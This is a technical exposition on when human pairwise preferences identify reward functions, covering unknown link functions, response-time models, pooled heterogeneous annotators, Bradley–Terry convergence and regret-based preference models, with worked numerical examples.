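In an earlier example, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, which makes the second reward gap about 1.6 times the first under either the logistic or the normal link. Suppose A also beats C 90% of the time. If the link is unknown, the second gap could be 1.01 or 1,000 times the first, because some increasing curve always passes through 70%, 80% and 90% at the three gaps.

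More options narrow the range. Suppose another summary, E, loses to B 65% of the time and beats C 68% of the time. The gap between B and E and the gap between E and C are both smaller than the gap between A and B, so the gap between B and C, which is their sum, is less than twice the gap between A and B.

Some decisions depend only on the order of the gaps between rewards, as in the earlier choice between a safe 0 and even chances of r_win or −10. If the chance of winning is instead one third, the risky action is best only when the gap between winning and safety is more than twice the gap between safety and losing, which means r_win is above 20. Values of 15 and 25 put the gaps in the same order, so each fits the same answers under some link, and the best action remains unknown.

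*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses the name Fechnerian, after the psychologist Gustav Fechner, for models with one link for all pairs. In these models, if people choose A over C more often than they choose B over C, then A has a higher reward than B, even if nobody has compared A with B.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed when the order of the gaps is enough to determine their sizes, in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Let p(a, b) be the probability that someone chooses a over b. Debreu's theorem has three conditions:

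- The probabilities of the two answers add up to one: p(a, b) + p(b, a) = 1.
- If p(a, b) is at least p(c, d), then p(a, c) is at least p(b, d).
- If p(b, a) ≤ q ≤ p(c, a), some option d has p(d, a) = q exactly.

Under these conditions, there is a utility function whose differences have the same order as the choice probabilities, and it is unique up to positive scaling and a constant shift. The second condition must hold if a single increasing link applies to every pair, because both of its parts are then equivalent to r(a) + r(d) being at least r(b) + r(c). The third, the richness condition, requires options to vary without gaps, as lotteries or amounts of money can.

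Richness matters because it guarantees midpoints between options. If A has a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 0, a rich set contains an option M that loses to A exactly as often as it beats C. The two gaps in reward must be equal, so M has a reward of ½. The same method finds options with rewards of ¼ and ¾, then eighths, and so on, which locates every option between A and C as precisely as we like. A finite set of summaries may contain no exact midpoints, but a large one usually has options close to them.

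### Learning a policy without the link

A developer who only wants a good policy may not need the sizes of the gaps. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, train a policy directly from comparisons under an unknown link, without fitting a reward function. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Shift the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction to get a second policy.
2. Generate N pairs of batches, each with D trajectories from the old policy and D from the new one.
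3. Ask people which batch in each pair has the higher average return.
4. Take a majority vote, then move the parameters in the random direction if the new policy won, or in the opposite direction if it lost.

A small shift in a random direction improves the policy if that direction points partly uphill, so the steps lead uphill on average. The algorithm needs only the sign of the difference between the policies, which the majority vote can supply under any increasing link function.

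The vote can favor the worse policy when returns vary. Suppose the old policy always has a return of 3, while the new one has a return of 4 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2.4. People who rarely make mistakes will prefer the new policy's trajectory about 60% of the time. If they compare batches of ten trajectories instead, the new policy's batch average exceeds 3 only 17% of the time, so the vote favors the old policy.

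Zhang and Ying prove that the smallest difference between policies that the vote can reliably detect is at most of order H/√D, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the highest possible return. They acknowledge that people may not be able to average a large batch accurately.

Their theorem guarantees progress towards a policy that small changes no longer improve, which may not be the best policy. One part of the error bound falls only with the fourth root of N, so halving that part takes 16 times as many comparisons per round. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is weak for a model with billions of them. Every round needs new answers, whereas a developer can reuse a learned reward function.

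### Asking which pair is easier

People can also report the order of the gaps directly. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show a labeller two pairs of trajectories. The labeller says which pair is easier to tell apart, then gives a preference for that pair only. Feng and colleagues connect these "distinguishability queries" to cardinal utility and report faster learning, particularly in classical control tasks.

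The method can work even for someone who never makes a mistake. In the gamble with even odds, if a person finds it easier to compare winning with safety than safety with losing, we can infer that r_win is above 10. The method also spares labellers from judging the harder pair. *DAPPER* (2025), a paper on learning robot skills from preferences, reports a human test in which participants judged about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable but could tell every pair apart once the behaviours differed enough.

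But a pair can be easy to judge because the noise is low, not because the gap is large. The answers then put the gaps in the wrong order, as win rates can in the earlier example of style and medical errors.

### Noise that differs between options

The Gaussian reward model allows for such differences by giving each option a mean reward r and its own standard deviation s. The chance that a beats b is the normal link applied to

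(r(a) − r(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²).

The order of the means survives, because the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time. The order of the gaps may not. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% and A beats C 85%. Both of these sets of values fit:

| Option | Mean, first fit | Standard deviation, first fit | Mean, second fit | Standard deviation, second fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
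| A | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the first fit B is closer to C, and in the second it is much closer to A. As the number of options grows, the number of win rates grows faster than the number of unknowns. Once we fix the shift and scale, three options give three win rates and four unknowns, while five give ten win rates and eight unknowns. With any number of options, we can still multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, or add a constant to all the means, without changing the win rates.

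*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* removes this ambiguity with two yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. These anchor questions correspond to two fixed thresholds, c₁ < c₂, on the reward scale. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which the normal link equals the response's pass rates at the two thresholds. Then

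s = (c₂ − c₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = c₁ + s·z₁.

With thresholds of 0 and 1, a response that passes them 69.1% and 30.9% of the time, respectively, has z-values of 0.5 and −0.5, so its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1. A response that passes them 99.4% and 0.6% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.2.

If the exact anchor rates are known for every response, the comparisons are unnecessary for identification, although they can still reduce estimation error. If the comparisons determine everything except the shift and scale, anchor rates for a single response fix both. The remedy assumes that annotators apply the same thresholds throughout and that the same noise affects both kinds of question.

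The paper's experiments used four datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. No annotators answered the anchor questions. Instead, the anchor labels came from the scores of an existing reward model or a language model judge, with thresholds set at fixed quantiles of the scores. The next table gives accuracy on two benchmarks for reward models built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using anchor labels from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

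| Training data and benchmark | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Gaussian, two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

Without anchors, the Gaussian model did about as well as Bradley–Terry, as expected if it can't separate means from noise. Some of the improvement with anchors may come from extra information, because the anchor labels also conveyed a strong model's evaluation of each response, which the other two methods did not receive. Better evidence for identification comes from a simulation in which the model with two anchors recovered the true means and variances, while models trained only on comparisons did not.

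### Noise that differs arbitrarily between pairs

If the noise can take any form for each pair, choice frequencies can fail to show even which of two options has the higher reward. Let d be the amount by which A seems better than B on one occasion, and let the reward gap be the average of d. Suppose d is 1 on 60% of occasions and −4 on the other 40%. People choose A 60% of the time, but the average of d is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so B has the higher reward.

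Such skewed noise can arise naturally. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a person choosing between a certain payment of 1 and a 5% chance of 20. She values a payment m at m^α, where α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 across occasions. She takes the safe payment whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. But the lottery's average utility is about 0.05 higher, because the lottery is far better than the safe payment when α is high. They also state the general result, already known to specialists, that without assumptions about the noise, choice probabilities can never determine which of two options has the higher average utility.

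People choose A more than half the time exactly when the median of d is positive, so the majority is right whenever the median and the mean of d have the same sign. Symmetric noise guarantees this, because the median then equals the mean.

Symmetry restores only the order, because the spread of the noise can still differ between pairs, as in Thurstone's example of the three specimens.

Defining the reward gap as the median instead of the mean could avoid the problem, but the median gaps between A and B and between B and C may not sum to the median gap between A and C. The medians can even form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no reward function could reproduce.

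### Using response times

Response times can replace some of the missing assumptions. People usually decide faster when the difference between the options is larger, even when they only have to say which of two numbers is bigger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that decision time falls as the size of d rises, but they don't assume a particular formula.

Under their main criterion, A's average utility is at least as high as B's if, by every possible response deadline, people have chosen A at least as often as B (Theorem 1). For example, A might lead by 20 choices to 10 after two seconds, 45 to 25 after four, and 60 to 40 in the end, and never fall behind in between.

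The proof is short. Answers before a given deadline are those where the size of d exceeds some value v. The criterion therefore means that d > v is at least as likely as d < −v for every positive v. The average of d is the integral of

P(d > v) − P(d < −v)

over all positive v, so it can't be negative.

In the lottery example, the fastest answers all favour the lottery, but the safe payment leads once all the answers are counted. Neither option leads at every deadline, so the criterion doesn't rank them. This avoids wrongly trusting the majority, but it doesn't identify the better option. The criterion can never directly contradict a majority, because the last deadline includes all the answers. It can do so indirectly when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the response times confirm that A is better than B and B is better than C, the majority for C over A must be misleading.

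If the noise is in fact symmetric, the criterion always finds the correct order. This remains true if independent random delays affect the times, provided the noise in utility can take any value.

With symmetric noise, times can also rank the gaps, even if the spread of the noise differs between pairs. Suppose A beats C with probability p and g is the gap between them. By symmetry, d exceeds 2g as often as it falls below 0, which happens with probability 1 − p. So the fastest fraction (1 − p)/p of the choices of A are those where d exceeds 2g. The slowest time among them depends only on g, and it is shorter when the gap is larger.

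Suppose A beats C 80% of the time, and the fastest quarter of those wins take up to 3 seconds. B beats C only 60% of the time, but the fastest two thirds of its wins take up to 2 seconds. B's reward therefore exceeds C's by more than A's does, so B has a higher reward than A even though it beats C less often. On a rich set of options, the midpoint argument from Debreu's theorem then determines the rewards up to scale and shift.

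If the same unknown link applies to every pair, response times can predict the win rate of a pair that nobody has compared (Theorem 3). For example, A might beat C 90% of the time and B might beat C 80% of the time. The prediction uses the time t within which people make 1/(2 × 0.8), or 62.5%, of their choices of B over C. If people make 77% of their choices of A over C within t, A should beat B about 69% of the time (0.9 × 0.77). The logistic link predicts 69.2% and the normal link predicts 67.0%, so response times also provide a test of the link.

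### The drift-diffusion model

We can infer the sizes of the reward gaps directly if we assume a specific model of how people decide. In the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches +a, when she picks the first option, or −a, when she picks the second. The total rises on average at a rate g, which equals the first option's reward minus the second's.

Let Y be 1 if she picks the first option and −1 if she picks the second, and let T be the decision time. The random fluctuations average out, so the average total at the moment of decision is g times the mean decision time. That total is always a or −a, so its average is also a times the mean of Y. Therefore

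g = a × (mean of Y)/(mean of T).

This argument does not depend on the size of the fluctuations, so the formula still works if some pairs are noisier than others, provided the barrier stays the same. If the barrier is unknown but constant, only the common scale of the gaps is unknown.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this identity to learn reward functions. It assumes fluctuations of a standard size, so the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a. The next table sets a = 1 and measures time in the model's units. The last two columns, which follow from the paper's variance formulas, give the number of answers about one pair needed to estimate its gap with a standard error of 0.1.

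| Gap | Better option wins | Mean decision time | Answers needed, choices only | Answers needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 240 | 130 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 1,400 | 210 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 | 550,000 | 500 |

The advantage is greatest for large gaps, where mistakes are too rare to be informative but decisions keep getting faster.

In real data, each pair may appear only once, so one can't average its times. Sawarni and colleagues first make a rough estimate of each pair's gap, g₀, and of its mean decision time, t. They then fit the final gaps g by minimising the average of

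(Y − (T − t)·g₀ − g·t)².

Because of the middle term, small errors in g₀ and t affect the fitted gaps only at second order. The method outperformed learning from choices alone on synthetic and semi-synthetic benchmarks, including one with preferences over images.

The timing model can be wrong in several ways. Recorded times include reading time, which the model treats as a separate delay. If the learner ignores a delay of 0.3 in each decision, the simple ratio gives 0.72 for a gap of 1 and 2.0 for a gap of 5, so the larger gap looks 2.8 times as large as the smaller one instead of five times. Sawarni and colleagues state that small errors in the assumed delay have only a second-order effect on their method, but they note that in language tasks the delay may depend on the text, so subtracting one constant may not be enough.

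A second problem is that people may be more careful with some pairs. If annotators double the barrier for medical questions, the formula with a fixed a halves the estimated gaps there. Checking a medical claim may also take minutes, which makes the gap look small even when correctness matters enormously. The weaker criterion of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues doesn't need a fixed barrier or a particular formula, but it too can fail if people answer impulsively, for example by quickly picking the longer response. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) treats response times and agreement between annotators as imperfect proxies for the strength of a preference, which is safer than treating the times as exact measurements.

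### What a Bradley–Terry fit converges to

Developers often fit a Bradley–Terry model without knowing whether its assumptions hold. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit is the Bradley–Terry model that minimises the average KL divergence between the true and predicted answer probabilities, weighting each pair by its share of the comparisons (Theorem 5.2). When the assumptions are wrong, the learned rewards therefore depend on which pairs people compare most often.

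Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 95% and A beats C 60%. No single increasing link fits these rates, because B does better than A against C but usually loses to A. Symmetric noise that differs between pairs can fit them, and the correct order is then A, B, C.

If people compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry rewards converge to 1.06 for A, 1.43 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. If they compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the rewards converge to 1.30, 1.17 and 0, which puts A first. Collecting more data with equal frequencies would not correct the ranking that puts B first, even though the majority of comparisons for each pair favors the better option.

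Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic preferences among 16 items. They altered one set of Bradley–Terry probabilities so that no rewards could reproduce them, but kept the best-fitting rewards the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the learned rewards was about 0.10 for the original probabilities and 0.07 for the altered ones. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original set and 6.6 for the altered one. Rewards that converge as data accumulate are therefore no evidence that the model is correct, and one has to check the predicted probabilities too.

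Even when the Bradley–Terry model fits the data perfectly, its rewards may have little to do with what people prefer. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model always fits when the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source is to produce it than the second. Suppose a developer labels a strong model's responses as chosen and a weak model's as rejected. A response that the strong model is three times as likely as the weak one to write gets a reward of log 3, or about 1.1, whether or not anyone would prefer it. If the developer instead makes each chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are no longer independent, and the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

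## What is lost when the answers come from many people?

Most preference datasets pool the answers of many annotators without using who gave which answer. Suppose 70% of people value A above B by 1, the other 30% value B above A by 10, and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. The larger group chooses A 73.1% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so A wins 51.2% of the pooled comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these answers puts A ahead by 0.05. But the average reward puts B ahead by 2.3, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3.

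The pooled win rate can't be converted back into the average reward gap here because the logistic curve isn't a straight line. Pooling averages the win rates of people with different gaps, and that average differs from the win rate at the average gap. If everyone had the average gap of −2.3, A would win only 9.1% of comparisons. The curve is also almost flat at −10, so the win rate barely changes when the smaller group's preference gets stronger. If that group valued B above A by 1,000 instead of 10, A's win rate would fall by less than 0.002 percentage points.

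The curve is almost straight near zero, so mild disagreement causes less error. With gaps of 0.1 and −1 instead of 1 and −10, the fitted gap is −0.21, close to the true average of −0.23.

### Populations that give the same answers

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) divides people into types, each with its own reward function. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to a constant, so a sensible combined ranking shouldn't change when we add a different constant to each type's rewards. Ranking by average reward meets this condition, unlike most other ways to combine people's rewards.

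Ranking options by the reward of the worst-off type fails this test. Suppose A is worth 1 to the first type and 5 to the second, while B is worth 3 to the first and 2 to the second. The lowest values are 1 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks higher. Adding 10 to all of the first type's rewards doesn't change anyone's answers, but the lowest values become 5 for A and 2 for B, so A now ranks higher. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums pass the test (Proposition 3.1), and giving everyone equal weight yields the average reward.

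Unfortunately, anonymous comparisons can't determine the ranking by average reward either. Shirali and colleagues prove this for any continuous preference model with at least two options and two types (Proposition 5.1). One version of the proof starts with two equally common types who are indifferent between all options except A. They choose A over any other option with probabilities 2/3 + x and 2/3 − x, so A wins two thirds of the pooled comparisons whatever x is. Its average lead in reward is

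½ log[(4/9 − x²)/(1/9 − x²)].

The paper omits the ½, which doesn't affect the argument. The lead is 0.69 at x = 0 and 1.41 at x = 0.3, and it grows without limit as x approaches 1/3.

The proof changes which option leads by mixing such groups with others in which the options are swapped. With two options, A and B, four equally common types of people might choose A 96.7%, 36.7%, 23.3% and 43.3% of the time. The pooled win rate is exactly 50%, but A's average reward is 0.34 higher than B's. Swapping the names of the options gives a second population, in which B's average reward is 0.34 higher. The pooled rate is still 50%, so no amount of anonymous data can distinguish the two populations.

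Another version of the proof multiplies everyone's rewards by some number γ and adds indifferent people until only a fraction 1/γ of the population has a preference. This leaves the average reward unchanged. With γ = 100, the opening example has 99% of people indifferent, 0.7% who prefer A by 100 and 0.3% who prefer B by 1,000. B's average reward is still 2.3 higher than A's, but A wins 50.2% of comparisons. As γ grows, every win rate approaches 50%, whichever option has the higher average.

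### What a single fitted reward represents

Developers usually fit one reward function to the pooled answers anyway. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if people compare all pairs equally often, a fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks the options by Borda count, which is each option's average win rate against the others (Theorem 3.1). This happens because the best fit makes each option's predicted average win rate match the observed one, and options with higher rewards have higher predicted rates.

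This explains why the fit in an earlier example ranked B first even though B usually lost to A. B's average win rate was 70%, while A's was 57.5%. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even when, in every pair, most answers favour the option with the higher average utility.

When people make no errors, an option's Borda count is the average of its percentile ranks in different people's preferences (Proposition 3.5). A person's least favourite option gets the same low rank whether she mildly dislikes it or would suffer badly from it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme that matters greatly to low-income students. Training on the fitted reward then makes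 the chatbot mention the grant less. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous in other settings.

The fitted reward can also favour an option that nobody feels strongly about. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types judge summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
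| Reward for type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, so it gets the highest fitted reward.

Borda counts also depend on how often people see each option. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing these frequencies could change the Borda ranking for 306 of them, and the top option for 136. They estimated each political group's rewards from its survey answers and calculated the comparisons from those rewards, so this result depends on their choice model.

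Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fit ranks options in the same order as the average reward if people's deviations from that average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each one (Theorem 3.2). Disagreement then acts like the noise in Thurstone's model. The summaries don't meet this condition, because people disagree much more about short and long ones than about medium ones.

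### Recovering separate groups from pooled answers

The impossibility results place no limit on the number of types or on their rewards. If there are exactly two types, the win rates from pooled comparisons usually determine both types' rewards and their shares of the population. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove this in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* for Bradley–Terry answers and at least five options (Theorem 4.1). The solution is unique up to swapping the types' labels and adding a constant to each type's rewards, for all combinations of rewards and shares outside a set of measure zero.

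Five options are needed because with fewer there are more unknowns than win rates. With n options, each of the two types has n − 1 reward gaps, and the split between the types is one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. There are n(n − 1)/2 win rates. Four options therefore give 6 win rates for 7 unknowns, while five give 10 win rates for 9 unknowns.

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrite the equations as polynomials. Using computer algebra, they check one well-chosen set of values and find only the two expected solutions, which differ in the types' labels. They then derive a theorem from algebraic geometry that extends this result to almost all other values.

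This is consistent with the impossibility results, because the two types that disagree only about A belong to the exceptional set, and the example that reverses the ranking has four types. But the learner has to know how many types there are. The same counting argument requires at least 2k + 1 options for k types, or at least 21 options for ten types. Zhang and colleagues prove only the two-type case. A dataset with only two responses per prompt has too few options even for two types.

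The theorem also relies on the logistic link within each type. Suppose half the people are indifferent and the other half give A, B and C rewards of 8, 4 and 0. A beats B 74.1% of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 75.0% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry reward can't reproduce these rates, because one that matched the first two would predict 89.1% for A over C. But the rates would be the same if everyone had rewards of 8, 4 and 0 and answered at random half the time. The average reward gap between A and B is 2 in the mixed population and 4 in the uniform one. Adding more options wouldn't distinguish these populations.

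Rankings of several options provide more information than pairwise comparisons because each ranking contains several judgements by the same person. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by assuming that people choose their favourite using Luce's weights, then choose again from what remains. In the population with two types who disagree only about A, pairwise comparisons can't determine x. But if people rank A and two other options, they put A first 50% of the time when x = 0 and 58% of the time when x = 0.3.

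Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, work out which rankings are enough. For two types, any of these will do:

- each person's top three, in order
- each person's top two, together with pairwise comparisons
- complete rankings of sets of four
- favourites from sets of two, three and four

Zhao and Xia prove strict identifiability, which covers even the exceptional combinations that Zhang and colleagues' result sets aside. They show that identification fails for k types if people rank only their top l₁ options and sets of l₂ options, and l₁ + l₂ is less than 2k. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) warns anyone who fits such a mixture to be careful when interpreting its parameters.

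### Asking the same person twice

Knowing that two answers came from the same person recovers some of the information lost in pooling. In the opening example, 37.4% of people who compare A and B twice choose A both times. If everyone had the same 51.2% chance of choosing A, only 26.2% would.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, use this idea to separate three features of the answers to a comparison, scoring a choice of A as 1, a choice of B as −1 and a non-answer as 0:

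- Aggregate direction, μ, is the average score.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance between people's own average scores.
- Hidden non-answers, α, are the proportion of answers that would be ties, refusals or abstentions if the annotators had that option.

Anonymous forced choices determine only μ. A 50–50 split gives μ = 0, which could mean that everyone is equally unsure (τ = 0, α = 0), that people belong to two camps that always disagree (τ = 1, α = 0), or that nobody has a preference (τ = 0, α = 1). In general, the data allow any non-negative α and τ that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ² (Theorem 3.1). For example, a 90–10 split limits α to 0.2 and τ to 0.36.

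Asking the same person a question more than once determines τ. Two people disagree more often than one person disagrees with herself, and the difference between these rates is τ/2. In the opening example the rates are 50.0% and 27.5%, so τ is 0.45. Letting people abstain determines α, and collecting both kinds of data determines all three quantities.

Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how many answers are enough to tell whether τ and α are above chosen thresholds. For one comparison, with both values at least 0.1 from their thresholds and a 5% chance of error, the bound is about 960 answers if people can abstain, 15,300 pairs of repeated answers, or 61,300 ordinary answers. These are worst-case guarantees, and in simulations much smaller samples were enough when the values were further from the thresholds. They tested the method only on synthetic data that met its assumptions.

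One assumption is that people without a preference are equally likely to choose either option when they have to answer. Another is that a person's repeated answers are independent, given her underlying preferences. If annotators remember and repeat their first answers, temporary uncertainty looks like lasting disagreement between them.

A non-answer can also reflect conflict within one person. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives the example of someone who must choose between saving her mother and saving 1,000 strangers. She may have strong reasons on both sides and be unable to decide, and a forced answer would conceal this. In the paper's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

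### From linked answers to average reward

Neither μ nor τ measures how much people care, because both depend only on how often people choose each option. Shirali and colleagues therefore assume a link function and use pairs of answers from the same person. The pooled win rate differs from the win rate at the average gap by about half the link function's second derivative times the variance of the gaps. They estimate that variance from the paired answers and use it to correct DPO. The approximation works best when disagreement is moderate.

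Exact recovery is possible if a representative of every type answers each comparison. Suppose the types are equally common and their gaps are d₁, …, dₖ. With β = 1, the odds that all of them choose A rather than all choosing B are the product of their individual odds, or

e^(d₁ + … + dₖ).

The logarithm of these odds, divided by k, is the average gap.

This can take an enormous amount of data. In the opening example, the panel needs seven people from the larger group and three from the smaller one. All ten would agree in about one of every 9,800 panels, and for each unanimous panel that chose A, nearly ten billion would choose B. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any DPO-style loss function that reliably finds the best policy must discard the panels whose members disagree (Theorem 6.2). Fitting a separate reward function for each type and averaging them avoids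 discarding these answers, provided the learner knows each annotator's type.

Shirali and colleagues tested the consensus method on language models with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The method's reward model correctly ranked pairs by average reward 93.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for an ordinary reward model. DPO scored 71.7% with the consensus method and 67.4% without it. The comparison favours the consensus method because the researchers resampled each panel's answers until everyone agreed, which used more simulated labels.

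### People who make errors at different rates

People may share a reward function but differ in β. Suppose half of them have β = 0.5 and the other half β = 5. Together they choose the better option 80.8% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 86.6% when it is 2. The Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 turns these rates into gaps of 1.44 and 1.86, so the second gap appears to be 1.3 times the first instead of twice the first.

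The order of the options is still correct, because the average of several logistic curves is an increasing link function. If we know how β varies across the population, we can invert the averaged curve and recover the true gaps. Otherwise, the link is unknown, as in the previous section. Either way, the same mix of people has to answer every comparison.

The problem is worse when people differ in both their rewards and β. A person's win rates determine only the product of the two, so the minority in the opening example might value B above A by 1 with β = 10, instead of by 10 with β = 1. Every answer would have the same probability as before, but A would have the higher average reward, by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Knowing who gave each answer wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Any estimate of average reward from choices alone needs an assumption about how β compares between people, and the results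 above assume it is the same for everyone.

### Response times in a mixed population

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, recover average reward from anonymous answers by also using the time each took. They assume everyone follows the drift-diffusion model described earlier, with the same barrier a but different reward gaps.

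The earlier formula, which divides the average choice by the average time, doesn't work for a mixed population. In the opening example, β = 1 corresponds to a = 0.5, and the formula puts A ahead by 0.07. Echenique and colleagues instead give each choice a weight w(T) that depends on its response time T. For fast answers, the weight is approximately

a/T − 1/a.

With a = 0.5, a choice made after 0.05 time units has a weight of 8.0, one made after 0.2 has a weight of 0.65, and one made after a full unit has almost no weight. Y is again 1 for a choice of A and −1 for a choice of B. Echenique and colleagues prove that w is the only smooth function for which the average of Y·w(T) equals a person's reward gap, whatever that gap is (Theorem 1). Since this is true of each person, the average of Y·w(T) over everyone equals the population's average gap, which is −2.3 in the example.

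If the barrier is unknown, the learner can estimate it from the fastest answers, because how often people decide very quickly depends mainly on the barrier. With enough data, the combined method recovers the average gap even if each person answers only once (Theorem 4). Echenique and colleagues extend this to rewards that are linear in known features, with different weights for each person.

Assuming a common barrier means assuming a common β. If the minority in the example were more careful and had twice the barrier, the method would treat their gap of 10 as about 3.5, and B's estimated lead would shrink from 2.3 to about 0.35. Careless answers are also a risk, because a random click after 0.01 time units would have a weight of 48.

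In simulations that met the method's assumptions, its error kept falling with more data, while the error of a Bradley–Terry fit levelled off. The results were only moderately worse when the barrier had to be estimated than when it was known.

Echenique and colleagues also used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, averaged the resulting weights on amount and delay, and tested how well each method recovered the direction of this average from up to 5,000 anonymous answers. The response-time method reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998 (an error of roughly 4 degrees), and a pooled Bradley–Terry fit reached 0.993 to 0.994 (roughly 6.5 degrees), so both methods were close on this two-feature problem. Because the target came from choices alone, the experiment couldn't test whether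 a common β was a reasonable assumption. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

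## What if people do not judge by the sum of rewards?

Most of the results above assume that people compare two segments by adding up the rewards in each. But people may also care about where a segment starts and where it leads. Knox and colleagues imagine two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a crash looks imminent at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. The scrape is the only penalty in either clip, so the first clip has the higher sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

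### Judging by regret

Their alternative is the regret model, in which people favour the segment that departs less from optimal action. Let V\*(s) be the expected return from state s if the agent acts optimally from then on. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return if it takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. The difference A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) is called the optimal advantage. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is the total that its actions give up:

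regret = [V\*(s₀) − Q\*(s₀, a₀)] + … + [V\*(sₙ₋₁) − Q\*(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)].

People choose segment a over segment b with probability F(regret(b) − regret(a)), where F is again logistic. If every action has a certain result and there is no discounting, the values of the states in the middle cancel, which leaves

regret = V\*(s₀) − (sum of rewards + V\*(sₙ)).

In the grid world with a reward of −1 per step, suppose two segments start five steps from the goal. One takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other takes two steps away from it and ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the older model predicts a tie. The regret model predicts that people choose the first segment 98.2% of the time.

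The two models agree when both segments start in the same state and run until the task ends, provided actions have certain results.

### Why zero regret reveals the optimal actions

Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based answers to all pairs of segments of a given length determine the set of optimal policies (Theorem 3.1). The theorem doesn't need the logistic link. It requires only that people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and each segment half the time if the regrets are equal. Noise-free answers meet this condition. The proof has three steps:

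1. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal.
2. Every state has an optimal action, so some segments have zero regret. These are the segments that never lose to another by majority.
3. An action is optimal in a state exactly when it occurs there in one of these top segments. Any reward function and discount factor that reproduce the answers must produce the same top segments, and therefore the same optimal policies.

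Judging by regret avoids the failure of summed reward in the gamble with even chances of r_win or −10. Winning and losing follow from the same decision, so they have the same regret. If r_win is 11, the risky action is the better decision, and people prefer both risky segments to the safe one, even the one that loses. If r_win is 9, they prefer the safe segment to both risky ones, so noise-free answers distinguish the two cases.

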